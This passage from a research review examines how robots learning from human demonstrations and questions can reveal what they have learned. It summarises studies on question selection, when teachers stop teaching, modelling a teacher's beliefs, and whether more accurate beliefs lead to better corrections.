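|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| Next move, after the last round | 3.31 | 4.00 |
| Destination, after the first round | 1.90 | 3.30 |
| Destination, after the last round | 3.90 | 4.80 |

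All four differences were significant, although the destination results exclude six people because of a data error. People chose from three destinations (either goal or neither), so guessing would average 1.67 correct answers. After the first round, people who had seen no runs predicted their robot's destination only slightly better than chance. Those who had seen the runs did not rate their understanding any higher, and the two groups found the task about equally demanding.

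This study therefore found more accurate beliefs and better teaching in the same people, which the Franka study did not try to measure. Watching the robot may have worked better here because a failed run also showed the teacher what to demonstrate next. If the robot gets stuck when it starts from the left, the teacher can demonstrate from the left. When a robot arm passes too close to a laptop, the correction is less obvious, because the teacher has to notice the distance among everything else the arm is doing. People in the grid study also saw five runs after every round and could adjust their teaching over several rounds, whereas people in the Franka study saw one replay before each task.

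The grid counted a run as successful if it ended at any goal the person had demonstrated, even if it should have gone to the other one. It would therefore show the teacher five successes out of five for an arm that delivered the coffee from every starting point but passed too close to the laptop each time.

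## Questions that reveal learning, and when teachers stop

A teacher also has to decide when to stop. Teaching is redundant once the robot has learned the task, but if the teacher stops too soon, the robot will still make mistakes. A robot that learns by asking questions can influence this decision by accident, because people tend to assume that it asks about what it hasn't learned.

Habibian and colleagues studied robots that show a person two paths and ask which is better. In their example, a robot arm puts away dishes, and the person wants it to stack them and to carry them close to the table so that they won't break if they fall. The robot has learned to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. If it chooses questions only for their information gain, it looks for two paths with very different heights. It might compare a path that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays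 high and never comes down to the stack. The person sees the second path fail to stack the dishes and wrongly concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking.

### How people read a question

To predict such misunderstandings, Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to look like what it has learned. If a feature is the same in both paths, the person takes the robot to be sure of it, and if the feature differs, they take the robot to be unsure. The model compares the average and spread of each feature in the question with the average and spread in the robot's learned behaviour:

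P(question | what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−squared distance between the two)

The person is assumed to remember only the last few questions and to treat the robot's knowledge as constant while it asks them.

Suppose a person thinks the robot either knows how to stack or is unsure about both stacking and height. The robot could ask question A, the misleading one, or question B, in which both paths stack the dishes.

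| Average ± spread | Stacking error | Carrying height |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that knows how to stack | 0 ± 0 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Robot unsure about both | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Question A (errors 0 and 0.8, heights 0.1 and 0.9) | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| Question B (errors 0 and 0, heights 0.2 and 0.8) | 0 ± 0 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |

The squared distance between question A and the robot that knows how to stack is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.33. For the robot that is unsure about both, it is only 0.01. If the person starts out undecided, question A lowers the probability that the robot knows how to stack from 50 to 42 percent, and three such questions lower it to 28 percent. Question B raises it to 58 percent, and three of those raise it to 72 percent. (These figures leave out a normalising term.)

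In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask sets of three questions chosen to be as revealing as possible under this model. They correctly rated it as less sure of the features it had not learned (p < .001). In a second survey of 50 people, there was no significant difference between questions that varied two uncertain features at once and questions that varied one at a time (p = .66). These results show that people can tell what a robot knows from questions chosen to reveal it. They don't show that questions chosen for information gain mislead people, because neither survey included such questions.

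### Gaining and revealing information

A question that is good at revealing what the robot knows may teach the robot nothing. For example, one path might carry the dishes low and then high, and the other high and then low. A viewer can see that the robot hasn't settled on a height, but the average height is the same in both paths, so the answer doesn't help the robot choose one. Habibian and colleagues therefore score each question on both counts:

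value of a question = information gain + λ × (probability the person would then give to what the robot has really learned)

The designer sets λ. At 0, the robot considers only what it will learn, and as λ grows, it gives more weight to what the person will understand. Suppose the robot would learn 0.6 bits from question A and 0.5 bits from question B, which has a smaller difference in height. With λ at 1, the questions' values are 0.6 + 0.42 = 1.02 and 0.5 + 0.58 = 1.08, so the robot asks question B. It would choose question A only if λ were below about 0.63.

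The balance shifts during teaching even though λ stays the same. Once the robot has learned most of what it needs, the two questions might yield only 0.06 and 0.05 bits, and their values become 0.48 and 0.63. The paper proves that if the person's preferences are fixed and their answers consistent, the information gain shrinks towards zero and the robot ends up choosing questions only to reveal what it has learned. By then, both paths in a question look much like the behaviour the robot has learned, so its questions preview what it would do if left alone.

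In simulations with 100 simulated people, a robot that used the combined score learned about as fast as one that considered only information gain. The simulated people found out no more about the robot's learning from the purely informative questions than from random ones. This second result partly follows from the simulation's design, because the simulated people interpreted questions with the same model that the robot used to choose them. They needed to remember more than one question, but the last three were enough.

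Ten people then answered eight questions from each kind of robot in each of three tasks. They rated the combined robot's questions as easier to answer, more revealing and better focused (p < .01 for each), but their ratings of what the two robots finally learned did not differ significantly (p = .233). The p-values are probably too small because the analysis assumed many more independent observations than there were people. The survey item closest to measuring redundancy was whether the robot "kept asking things I thought it already knew". The researchers did not test the answers to this item because they were inconsistent with the answers to its paired item.

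### The follow-up study

A second group of ten people did two tasks that tested whether a better understanding of the robot had practical benefits. Each person worked with both kinds of robot, and the order varied.

In the first task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to put it at the front or the back. Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented it from learning about the cup. After 12 questions, participants rated how well it had learned each preference. With the purely informative robot, their ratings stayed near the middle of the scale for all three, so they didn't recognise what it had and hadn't learned. With the combined robot, they correctly judged that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. The ratings of the two robots differed significantly for all three preferences (p < .001).

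The second task was stacking dishes, and this time the robot could learn everything. Participants could stop teaching and put the robot to work after any question, up to a maximum of 12. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six with the combined robot, roughly two to four more than necessary. They answered all 12 with the informative robot, eight to ten too many, and might have continued without the limit.

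A robot was "ready" when its behaviour earned less than 0.2 below the best possible reward for the person. Researchers can't observe a real person's weights, so they can only estimate when each robot became ready. For one participant, who changed their mind several times about what they wanted, it was unclear when the robot was ready.

The study is small, but the difference of about six questions is large. The result from the first task suggests that people kept answering the informative robot because its questions still included plainly wrong paths, since a person who sees two acceptable paths has little reason to continue.

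These results show that revealing questions can give people more accurate beliefs and save them redundant answers, but not that people with more accurate beliefs choose better corrections, because the robot chose every question. Participants could only pick a path, say they didn't know, or stop. Those who realised that the robot had not learned about the cup could not demonstrate their preference. By contrast, people who taught with the inflatable sleeve built by Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues chose which part of the task to teach again. A similar test here would let people give one demonstration of their own after the questions and measure how often it was about the cup.

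Some participants also didn't know which part of a question to answer. If one path carries the dishes at the right height but doesn't stack them, and the other stacks them but goes too high, the person has to decide which fault is worse. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose based on the preference that mattered more to them. They now suspect that a question can vary several features when it is meant to reveal what the robot knows, but should vary only one when it is meant to help the robot learn.

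### Teachers who stop too early

In the stacking task, the problem was teachers who went on too long. In an older experiment, teachers stopped too early or went on too long, depending on whether the robot asked questions. For *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught four concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot with a movable head and ears that light up. A "house", for instance, was any pink paper triangle above a paper square. Teachers could show Simon an arrangement and either say whether it was a house or test Simon by asking. They were told to continue until they were satisfied or thought Simon had stopped making progress.

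When Simon asked no questions, teachers overestimated how much it had learned. Only six of the 24 taught it the exact concept, and the other 18 stopped too early. Simon could tell apart 552 arrangements, and teachers found it hard to keep track of which possibilities their examples had ruled out. When Simon asked questions, it learned more accurately and teachers' estimates were closer to the truth, but they now underestimated its progress and kept teaching after it had learned the concept. The questions therefore saved no significant time. Teachers also gave about as many uninformative examples as they did without questions.

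Simon's questions may have contributed to the underestimates. Simon could ask the teacher to replace only one of the two shapes at a time, so it sometimes had to ask about an arrangement it could already classify to reach a useful one. A teacher who answered such a question would have had reason to think that Simon didn't know the answer. Several teachers tested Simon on the arrangement instead, and found that it did.

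The comparison has two weaknesses. Everyone taught without questions first, so practice may have helped in the later sessions. Each version of Simon also learned one fixed concept, although the researchers tried to make the four concepts equally difficult.

When a robot stops asking questions, its teacher may still doubt that it has finished learning. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes the pilot for this experiment, in which Simon requested examples by pointing, looking and changing the colour of its ears. One teacher followed all its requests and taught it four concepts perfectly. But he was "skeptical" when the requests stopped, so he tested Simon many times and added examples it hadn't asked for. About 12 percent of his examples gave it no new information.

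In the pilot, five of the seven teachers who saw Simon's request gestures misread them, and about 30 percent of their examples were uninformative, compared with about 16 percent for the two teachers whose robot made no such gestures. Chao and colleagues suggest that the teachers who misread the gestures thought Simon was keeping track of the lesson, and so stopped keeping track themselves. The sample is too small to establish this, but it is a plausible explanation for how a poorly understood signal could cause more redundant teaching than no signal.

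Polite acknowledgements can also give a false impression of progress. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, and it responded aloud after each movement they demonstrated. Five participants said these responses made them think it understood well, until it made mistakes. Such a response shows only that the robot registered the demonstration. If the robot doesn't perform the dance during the lesson, its teacher may stop teaching before discovering that it hasn't learned the dance.

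More recent evidence on when teachers stop is limited. In the card-sorting study in *What Do You Think I Think?*, people made slightly fewer premature attempts to end the session when the robot modelled their beliefs, but the difference was not quite significant. The number of cards they sorted after the robot had learned the rule did not differ significantly either.

Teachers may also stop for reasons unrelated to what they think the robot has learned. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that some people who leave a robot to explore alone have run out of ideas. Others hold back temporarily to test whether the robot can manage without them. A teacher who thinks the robot has finished learning might continue if told that it hasn't, but one who has run out of ideas also needs to know what to show it.

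### Letting the robot decide

If people find it hard to judge when a robot has learned enough, the robot could decide instead. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives a condition for when a robot should stop asking questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the same approach, in which the program ends once another question is not worth asking.

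Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to demonstrations. Their robot calculates how far its behaviour might fall short of the best possible, on a scale where random behaviour scores 1:

regret = (reward of the best behaviour − reward of the robot's behaviour) / (reward of the best behaviour − reward of random behaviour)

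If the best behaviour earns 10 points, random behaviour earns 0 and the robot's earns 8, the regret is 0.2. The true weights are unknown, so the robot draws many sets of weights from its estimate and calculates the regret under each. It reports that it has had enough demonstrations when it is 95 percent confident that the regret is below a limit the person has chosen. With 100 sets of weights, at least 95 must give a regret below the limit, and in practice the robot requires slightly more to allow for chance in the draw.

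Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first has the robot stop when its behaviour hasn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. A person watching the robot might well use the same rule, but it can fail if the demonstrations were similar to one another. The second has the robot set aside some demonstrations and stop when it can predict all the ones it set aside. Eleven people taught a simulated robot under each rule, in a grid and in a driving game, without knowing which rule was in use.

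| | Regret below 0.3 | Behaviour unchanged | Predicts demonstrations set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of situations demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of situations demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Rating of the result (1 to 5), grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Rating of the result (1 to 5), driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule required significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both settings. Its results also received the highest ratings, but those differences were not significant. People gave over 60 percent fewer demonstrations than simulated teachers who chose situations at random, probably because people chose more informative situations. Participants did not decide when to stop in any of the conditions, so the study doesn't show how much redundant teaching the rule would prevent.

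A robot that decides for itself when it is ready doesn't rely on the teacher's mental model, but its decision depends on the accuracy of its own estimate. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot has every feature the person cares about. An arm with no feature for the laptop could calculate a very low regret and announce that it was ready while still passing too close to the laptop. The same could happen if the arm mistook a neglected feature for an unimportant one. In either case, the teacher would have to notice the problem and reject the announcement.

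## Robots that model what the teacher believes about them

A robot that reports whatever it is least sure of may tell the teacher something they already know. A teacher who has pulled the robot's arm away from a laptop three times doesn't need to hear that the robot is uncertain about laptops. But they may not know that it has learned to keep the cup upright, and may go on demonstrating that. Some researchers have therefore given robots an estimate of the teacher's mental model. The robot compares what the teacher thinks it has learned with what it has actually learned, and tells the teacher where the two differ. Psychologists use the term "second-order theory of mind" for the ability to represent what someone else thinks about one's own beliefs.

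The idea goes back at least to *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012), which proposed a learner that would interrupt a lesson to say that it was clear on one thing but less certain about another.

### Choosing what to tell the teacher

Every disclosure takes some of the teacher's attention, so the robot has a reason to choose the one that corrects the teacher's belief most. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, measure a person's misunderstanding by how improbable the truth seems to them:

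misunderstanding in bits = −log₂ (probability the person gives to the robot's true state)

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm has learned to keep the cup upright but has not learned about the laptop. The teacher is 90 percent sure that it has learned about the cup, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that it has not learned about the laptop. If these beliefs are independent, the misunderstanding is −log₂(0.9 × 0.2) = 2.5 bits. Telling the teacher about the cup would remove 0.15 bits, and telling them about the laptop would remove 2.3. Now suppose the robot's own estimate is the same, but a different teacher is 95 percent sure that it has not learned about the laptop and only 30 percent sure that it has learned about the cup. The robot should then mention the cup, which would remove 1.7 bits, rather than the laptop, which would remove 0.07.

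Persiani and Hellström tested the method with ten people, who read a warehouse robot's plan one action at a time and guessed its goal. When the robot began with the most informative actions, people guessed correctly 85 percent of the time after about two actions. To reach the same accuracy, they needed about half the plan when the robot listed its actions from last to first, and almost all of it when the robot started at the beginning. The participants did not teach the robot, and they all began without knowing its goal. A teacher halfway through a lesson has had time to form more specific mistaken beliefs, which the robot would first have to detect.

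### Inferring a belief from what people do

*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) describes how teachers can misjudge a robot that chooses its feedback without considering them. If the robot repeats a statement because the topic is still the most informative one, the teacher may conclude that it is stuck. If it brings up one pile of cards while the teacher is working on another, it may seem confused. In both cases the teacher may go back over something the robot has already learned. To prevent this, the robot has to estimate what the teacher concludes from its feedback and what the teacher expects it to conclude from a lesson.

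A robot can model the teacher's belief by starting with a guess and updating it with everything the teacher has seen. However, the robot doesn't know what the teacher believed at the start or what they noticed. It could ask them, as Richter and colleagues did to calculate their Mental Model Mismatch score, which would help but interrupt the lesson. It can also look for evidence in what the teacher does.

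Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how well a program could infer people's beliefs about a robot from their actions. Participants steered a character across a grid, past a simulated robot. The researchers told them whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed spot or chase them, and checked that they understood. The program then inferred which of the four behaviors each participant expected, using only their moves and goal. On data from 92 people, it was right 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

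In most of its errors, it confused the two robots that were safe to walk past with each other, or the two that weren't. People move in much the same way around robots they consider equally dangerous, so their movements reveal only the parts of a belief that affect what they do. A robot being taught might not need more than that, since a false belief that doesn't change the teacher's correction does no immediate harm. But Brooks and Szafir kept each participant's belief fixed, and a teacher's belief changes during a lesson.

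### The card-sorting task

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni built a learner that uses both kinds of evidence. A person teaches it a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, with three values for each. Each rule uses only one of these features. For example, a rule might send red cards to bin 1 and blue cards to bin 2, and let green cards go in either. There are 24 possible rules, six for each feature.

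On each turn, the teacher places a card and the learner makes a statement about the rule. The teacher can try to end the session at any time, but it continues if the learner does not yet know the rule.

The researchers score each card by its relative information gain, which is its information gain divided by that of the best card available.

To see how this works, suppose the learner simply rules out every rule that a card contradicts. The teacher begins by putting a red card in bin 1. This rules out any rule that sends red, or the card's fill, number or shape, to bin 2, and leaves 16 of the 24. The teacher then puts another card in bin 1:

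| Next card | Rules left | Information gain in bits | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with only the shape changed | 14 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Red, with fill, number and shape all changed | 10 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Green, with fill, number and shape all changed | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best card is green, a colour the rule doesn't mention. A teacher who is thinking about red and blue may easily overlook it.

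### Two biases in the teacher

The learner's model of the teacher includes two biases that could cause this kind of mistake. One is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging probability by resemblance. A teacher who relies on it expects a card that resembles the rule to teach the rule well, so they keep placing red and blue cards and neglect cards that would rule out other rules.

The other bias is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In this task, the teacher comes to expect statements about the rule they have in mind, which involves red and bin 1. They are not prepared for a statement about diamonds, even if the learner still has to rule out diamonds. The program uses the same similarity formula for both biases, applying it to what the teacher thinks the learner infers from a card for the representativeness heuristic, and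 to what the teacher infers from the learner's statements for confirmation bias.

The learner keeps several candidate models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly similarity affects the teacher's judgement. Each model includes an estimate of what the teacher currently thinks the learner knows, and predicts which card the teacher will place next. When the teacher places the card a model predicted, the learner treats that model as more probable. The learner thus works out at the same time how biased the teacher is and what the teacher probably believes about the learner.

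### Two kinds of statement

By default, the learner makes a confidence statement, which concerns something it would gain a lot from settling. It begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how certain the learner is, as in "I think the Class is Shape." ("Class" is the study's word for the feature that the rule uses.)

When the learner detects a mistaken belief, it adds an understanding statement, which addresses what the teacher seems to be trying to teach. In one example, the learner acknowledges that the teacher seems to be teaching it a rule about shape, then adds that "it's still possible that the Class is Fill." A teacher who thought the lesson was finished now knows which alternative to rule out.

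With only one candidate teacher, the formula for deciding whether to add this statement reduces to:

value of the statement = learner's belief × belief the teacher attributes to it × difference between the two

Suppose the learner gives shape a probability of 60 percent, but the teacher thinks it gives 95 percent. Multiplying the two probabilities by the difference between them gives a value of 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.20. If the teacher instead thinks the learner gives 25 percent, the difference is the same, but the value falls to 0.05. The learner speaks when the value passes a threshold that the researchers chose by trial. It is therefore quicker to correct a teacher who overestimates its probability than one who underestimates it, which would help more with teachers stopping too soon than with redundant teaching.

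### The thirty-person study

The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30, after excluding three who had not understood the task and two whose software failed. Each person taught three virtual learners, in an order that varied between people. Participants could earn up to a dollar extra by ending each session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

Two of the learners did not model the teacher and could make only confidence statements. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers let these learners make two statements at once on some turns:

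| Learner | When it makes two statements | What the two statements are |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-modelling | When its model detects a mistaken belief | Understanding and confidence |
| Matched timing | When the belief-modelling learner would have done so | Two confidence statements |
| Random timing | At random | Two confidence statements |

This design separates the timing of the feedback from its content. On turns with one statement, all three learners make the same kind of statement, so the researchers attribute any difference in the next card to how the learners decide when to say more. On turns with two statements, the belief-modelling and matched learners use the same timing and differ only in what they say.

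| Relative information gain of the next card | After one statement | After two statements |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-modelling compared with matched timing | No significant difference reported | Higher (p < .0025) |
| Belief-modelling compared with random timing | Higher (p < .0006) | Higher (p < .003) |
| Matched timing compared with random timing | Higher (p < .025) | No significant difference reported |

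The result after two statements is good evidence that the understanding statements led people to choose better cards. The random learner often made two statements early in a session, when many cards are informative and even a careless choice scores well. The other learners first made two statements on about the third turn, so the researchers left out the random learner's first two turns. The comparison with the matched learner did not need this adjustment.

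The result after one statement is harder to interpret. The belief-modelling and matched learners make a single statement only when the model detects no errors in the teacher's beliefs, which is also when the teacher has been choosing good cards. The random learner makes single statements regardless of how well the teacher is doing. The next card could therefore be better on average for the first two learners even if the timing of their feedback had no effect.

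The understanding statements may also have helped for a simpler reason that doesn't require the nested model. The teacher can learn what to rule out next from a statement like "It's still possible that the Class is Fill." A learner with no model of its teacher could also say that it thinks the rule is about shape but might be about fill, and the study did not include such a learner.

Better cards did not clearly improve the sessions. People used fewer cards in total with the belief-modelling learner than with the matched learner (p < .044), but the overall difference between the three learners was not quite significant. The number of surplus cards, the time people spent choosing a card and the length of the session did not differ significantly. People rated the belief-modelling learner's feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others), but were no more confident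 that they understood what it had learned. Many said the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. There were only 24 possible rules, so most people could probably teach any of the three adequately.

### The scout game

While people taught a team of simulated robots, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022) repeatedly asked them what they thought the robots knew. The card study measured teachers' confidence but did not include this question.

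Each participant commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe route across a map. The scouts had four goals: to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. Only the participant saw how much each goal mattered, as percentages that added up to 100. The scouts began by giving each goal 25 percent. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

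The scouts learned from this feedback in two steps. They first assumed that people tend to accept routes that serve the goals they value, as the noisily rational model predicts. They then assumed that the participant was also trying to teach them, and would prefer the feedback that moved the scouts' estimate closest to the truth.

An example with a single goal shows what the second step adds. Suppose the scouts give saving time a weight of 0.5, and would raise it to 0.6 if the person accepted a route or lower it to 0.4 if they rejected it. If the true weight is 0.9, accepting brings the scouts much closer to it than rejecting does, so a person who is teaching will probably accept. If the true weight is 0.55, the choice makes little difference. With a reliability of 10 in the paper's formula, the probability of accepting is 83 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second. Because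 an acceptance is 1.5 times as likely if the true weight is 0.9, the scouts can raise their estimate further than the first step would.

This reasoning works only if the participant roughly knows the scouts' current estimate, so the scouts also had to reveal it. They did this by always proposing the routes that looked best under that estimate. Proposing the most informative routes instead could have misled the participant about the scouts' values, because the scouts would usually have been very unsure about those routes.

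Yuan and colleagues gave three groups of 45 people different amounts of explanation. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a sentence about what each route was good for, such as being among the best for saving time. The third group also saw each route's costs and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. Every two rounds, participants used sliders to show how important they thought the scouts considered each goal.

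The researchers compared rankings of the four goals using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| | Routes only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' ranking and the true one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Participants' accuracy about the scouts' estimate, from start to end | No improvement | Improved | Improved, and highest at the end |
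| Average playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

Both kinds of explanation helped the scouts learn, and the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not significant. The full explanation gave people a more accurate idea of what the scouts had learned than the brief one (p = .031 at the end), but they didn't teach the scouts significantly better. It also made the game about ten minutes longer. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups.

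Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy with the map and the proposals to use the extra detail. They also note that a participant had only eight possible responses per round, since each of three routes could be accepted or rejected. A rough idea of the scouts' values may have been enough to find the best response.

The brief explanations may have helped in some way other than improving people's beliefs about the scouts. A quarter of the way through the game, the scouts in the explanation groups had learned more than the others. But it was only at the end that people who saw the brief explanations estimated the scouts' values significantly better than people who saw only routes. The explanations also described the routes, and someone whose mission is to save time can accept a route that saves time without knowing what the scouts think of the mission.

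All three groups taught scouts that used the same learning program, so the experiment tests the explanations, not the model of the teacher. The scouts chose how to word their explanations using people's satisfaction ratings rather than by looking for mistakes in their beliefs. The researchers excluded 13 people with outlying results, which may have made the differences between groups look more consistent than they were.

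### Teachers who do not know the robot's estimate

The scouts assume that the person knows their current estimate. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its simulated person has to work out the robot's belief from its actions, by keeping 100 guesses at that belief and favouring those that would explain the robot's latest action. In two simple games, robots taught by this simulated person learned the person's preferences better than robots trained with three existing methods.

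The simulations also show that an accurate belief about the robot isn't enough for good teaching. Li and colleagues varied how reliably the simulated person chose the best action. The most reliable person learned the robot's belief after about 80 steps, and a less reliable one after about 140, but the robot estimated the less reliable person's preferences better. The researchers attribute this to a highly reliable person being less likely to choose actions that teach. Their robot plans as though the person's belief about it were already correct, so it would not detect a mistaken belief that it ought to address.

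### The cost of nested models

A robot that models its teacher's beliefs must consider far more possibilities than one that models only the task. Suppose the robot expresses its certainty about each feature in steps of 10 percent, from 0 to 100. The teacher might then believe the robot has any of 11 levels of certainty about one feature. For eight features, there are 11⁸ combinations, or about 214 million, and the robot has to estimate the probability of each.

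The card-sorting learner is based on the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), a general method for this problem that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005). An I-POMDP builds beliefs in levels. At the lowest level, an agent has beliefs only about the world. At the next, it also has beliefs about another agent's lowest-level beliefs, and so on. Woodward and Wood note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of levels and with how many steps ahead the robot plans.

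Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni use the method only to track beliefs. Their learner skips the part that takes the most computation, which is planning how a statement now might affect the cards the teacher places several turns later. They acknowledge that the amount of computation is still an obstacle to using the approach for more complex tasks.

Current language models are unreliable at reasoning about people's beliefs, which limits their use for estimating what a teacher believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on stories in which people see different events. When the models answered directly, they were right 73.5 percent of the time about what one person believes, but only 44.6 percent of the time about what one person thinks another believes, which is the kind of reasoning a robot needs to model its teacher's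 beliefs about it.

You et al. got better results on harder questions, where three or more people's beliefs are nested inside one another, by splitting the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The language model lists once who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, and the program works out the answers from that list. A robot could keep much of the list itself, because it has a record of everything it has said and done in front of the teacher, but it would still have to guess what the teacher noticed.

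### When the robot misjudges the teacher

A robot can also be wrong about whether the person is teaching at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while someone who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. If grass is not allowed, both take the pavement.

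Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that grass is forbidden, then sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, the probability rises to 67 percent. If it assumes that the person is teaching, the probability rises to 100 percent, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking, a robot that assumed they were teaching has become certain from weak evidence.

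Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught does no better, and may do worse, than one that is being taught but doesn't account for it. The proof holds for any task in which the person and the robot have the same goal, as long as the person's attempts to teach the second robot don't make it do worse.

They then tested both assumptions on demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom had been asked to teach. Even with the people asked to teach, the robot that assumed it was being taught did slightly worse than the simpler robot, though not significantly. This was partly because only 70 percent of that group behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of someone just doing the task. The scouts built by Yuan and colleagues make the same assumption about their users and may have the same problem.

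The card-sorting learner can misread its teacher too. In one published simulation, an unbiased teacher was teaching it to put diamonds in bin 1. On the fifth turn, the learner replied that the teacher seemed to want squiggles there, "but it still could be Diamond." A real teacher might also choose a poor card because they are tired or haven't worked out how to teach the rule, and the learner would have to explain that choice with one of its two biases.

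Such an error does less damage when the robot uses its model of the teacher only to decide what to say. The teacher hears an unnecessary sentence, but what the robot reports about its own uncertainty is still true, and the teacher can see that the robot has misunderstood them. The greater danger is that a robot will stay silent because it wrongly thinks the teacher already knows about a problem. The card-sorting learner reduces this danger by stating its confidence on every turn, whatever it thinks the teacher believes.

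## Do more accurate beliefs themselves improve corrections?

Correcting a teacher's belief is useful only if the belief affects how they teach. The argument for disclosure has three steps: disclosure makes the teacher's belief more accurate, the more accurate belief leads to a better correction, and the better correction teaches the robot more. On the second step, Hilpert and colleagues write that efficient teaching requires a mental model that matches what the robot can do. But most experiments vary only the disclosure and measure only what the robot learns.

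Suppose 20 teachers hear the coffee-carrying arm report that it is unsure about the laptop, 20 others hear no report, and the arm learns more from the first group. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the report probably caused the difference. But it could have done so without changing what anyone believed about the robot. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, discuss the general criticism that experiments can show that a treatment works without showing how.

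Explanations can make people feel better informed without improving their understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which show a user what change to the input would have changed a program's output. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly improved people's measured understanding, but those that gave a single changed value did not. According to the paper, people in earlier studies fairly consistently felt that single-value explanations helped, though several objective tests found no improvement.

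Measuring teachers' beliefs as well as their corrections helps, but it does not settle whether more accurate beliefs improve corrections. Suppose that a signal makes beliefs more accurate for 60 of 100 teachers, and that these 60 would choose good corrections whatever they believed. The other 40 misread the signal, as some people mistook the PR2's gaze for a nod, and their beliefs become less accurate by the same amount. These 40 rely on their beliefs, so their corrections get worse. On average, the signal makes beliefs more accurate and more accurate beliefs improve corrections, yet the signal's effect on beliefs makes corrections worse. Imai (2011) explains that an experiment of this kind cannot show even whether the effect through the intermediate step (here, beliefs) is positive or negative unless researchers assume that nothing unmeasured influences both that step and the outcome, which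 no test can confirm.

### Other ways disclosure could work

Mentioning the laptop makes people look at it, perhaps even if they think the robot has already learned to avoid it. Disclosure can also be an instruction that people can follow without thinking about what the robot knows, as with the wristband that signalled "up or down". In the Franka study by Merker and colleagues, the experimenters told participants to give a demonstration that "explicitly focuses on just what the robot doesn't understand", so naming a feature told them what to demonstrate.

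Feedback may also motivate people to teach more, and they may then do better through practice alone. Richter and colleagues report that after a first round of positive feedback, 54 percent of those who received feedback based on their intentions increased their teaching, compared with 47 percent of those who were told only whether the robot had learned anything. By the fifth round, the figures were 29 and 27 percent. The paper describes these as percentages of participants, but a group of 50 people cannot produce the exact first figure, 54.37 percent, so they may be percentages of the occasions on which someone received feedback.

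Finally, disclosure can change how the robot learns from the teacher. In the Franka study, much of the benefit disappeared when the robot trusted all features equally. The follow-up study by Merker and colleagues provides weak evidence that people contributed too. In simulation, adding explanations to the ordinary method of asking questions lowered the robot's final score. With 12 real people, adding them raised the score after ten questions. The robot interpreted the answers the same way in both cases, so the people may account for the difference. A simulated person takes every feature into account even without an explanation, while a real one has to compare four features across two moving pictures and may lose track of some. The explanations could have fixed that by directing people's attention, without making their beliefs about the robot more accurate.

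### A radio station that listeners could adjust

The most direct evidence is more than ten years old and comes from software that people adapt to their own needs. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) studied 62 people who used AuPair, an internet radio program that recommended music. A listener started a station by naming an artist, and could then rate songs, explain what was wrong with one ("too mellow"), or tell the program to prefer or avoid music that fit a certain description. Someone who understands the program knows that a specific word such as "Merseybeat" steers it better than a broad one such as "oldies".

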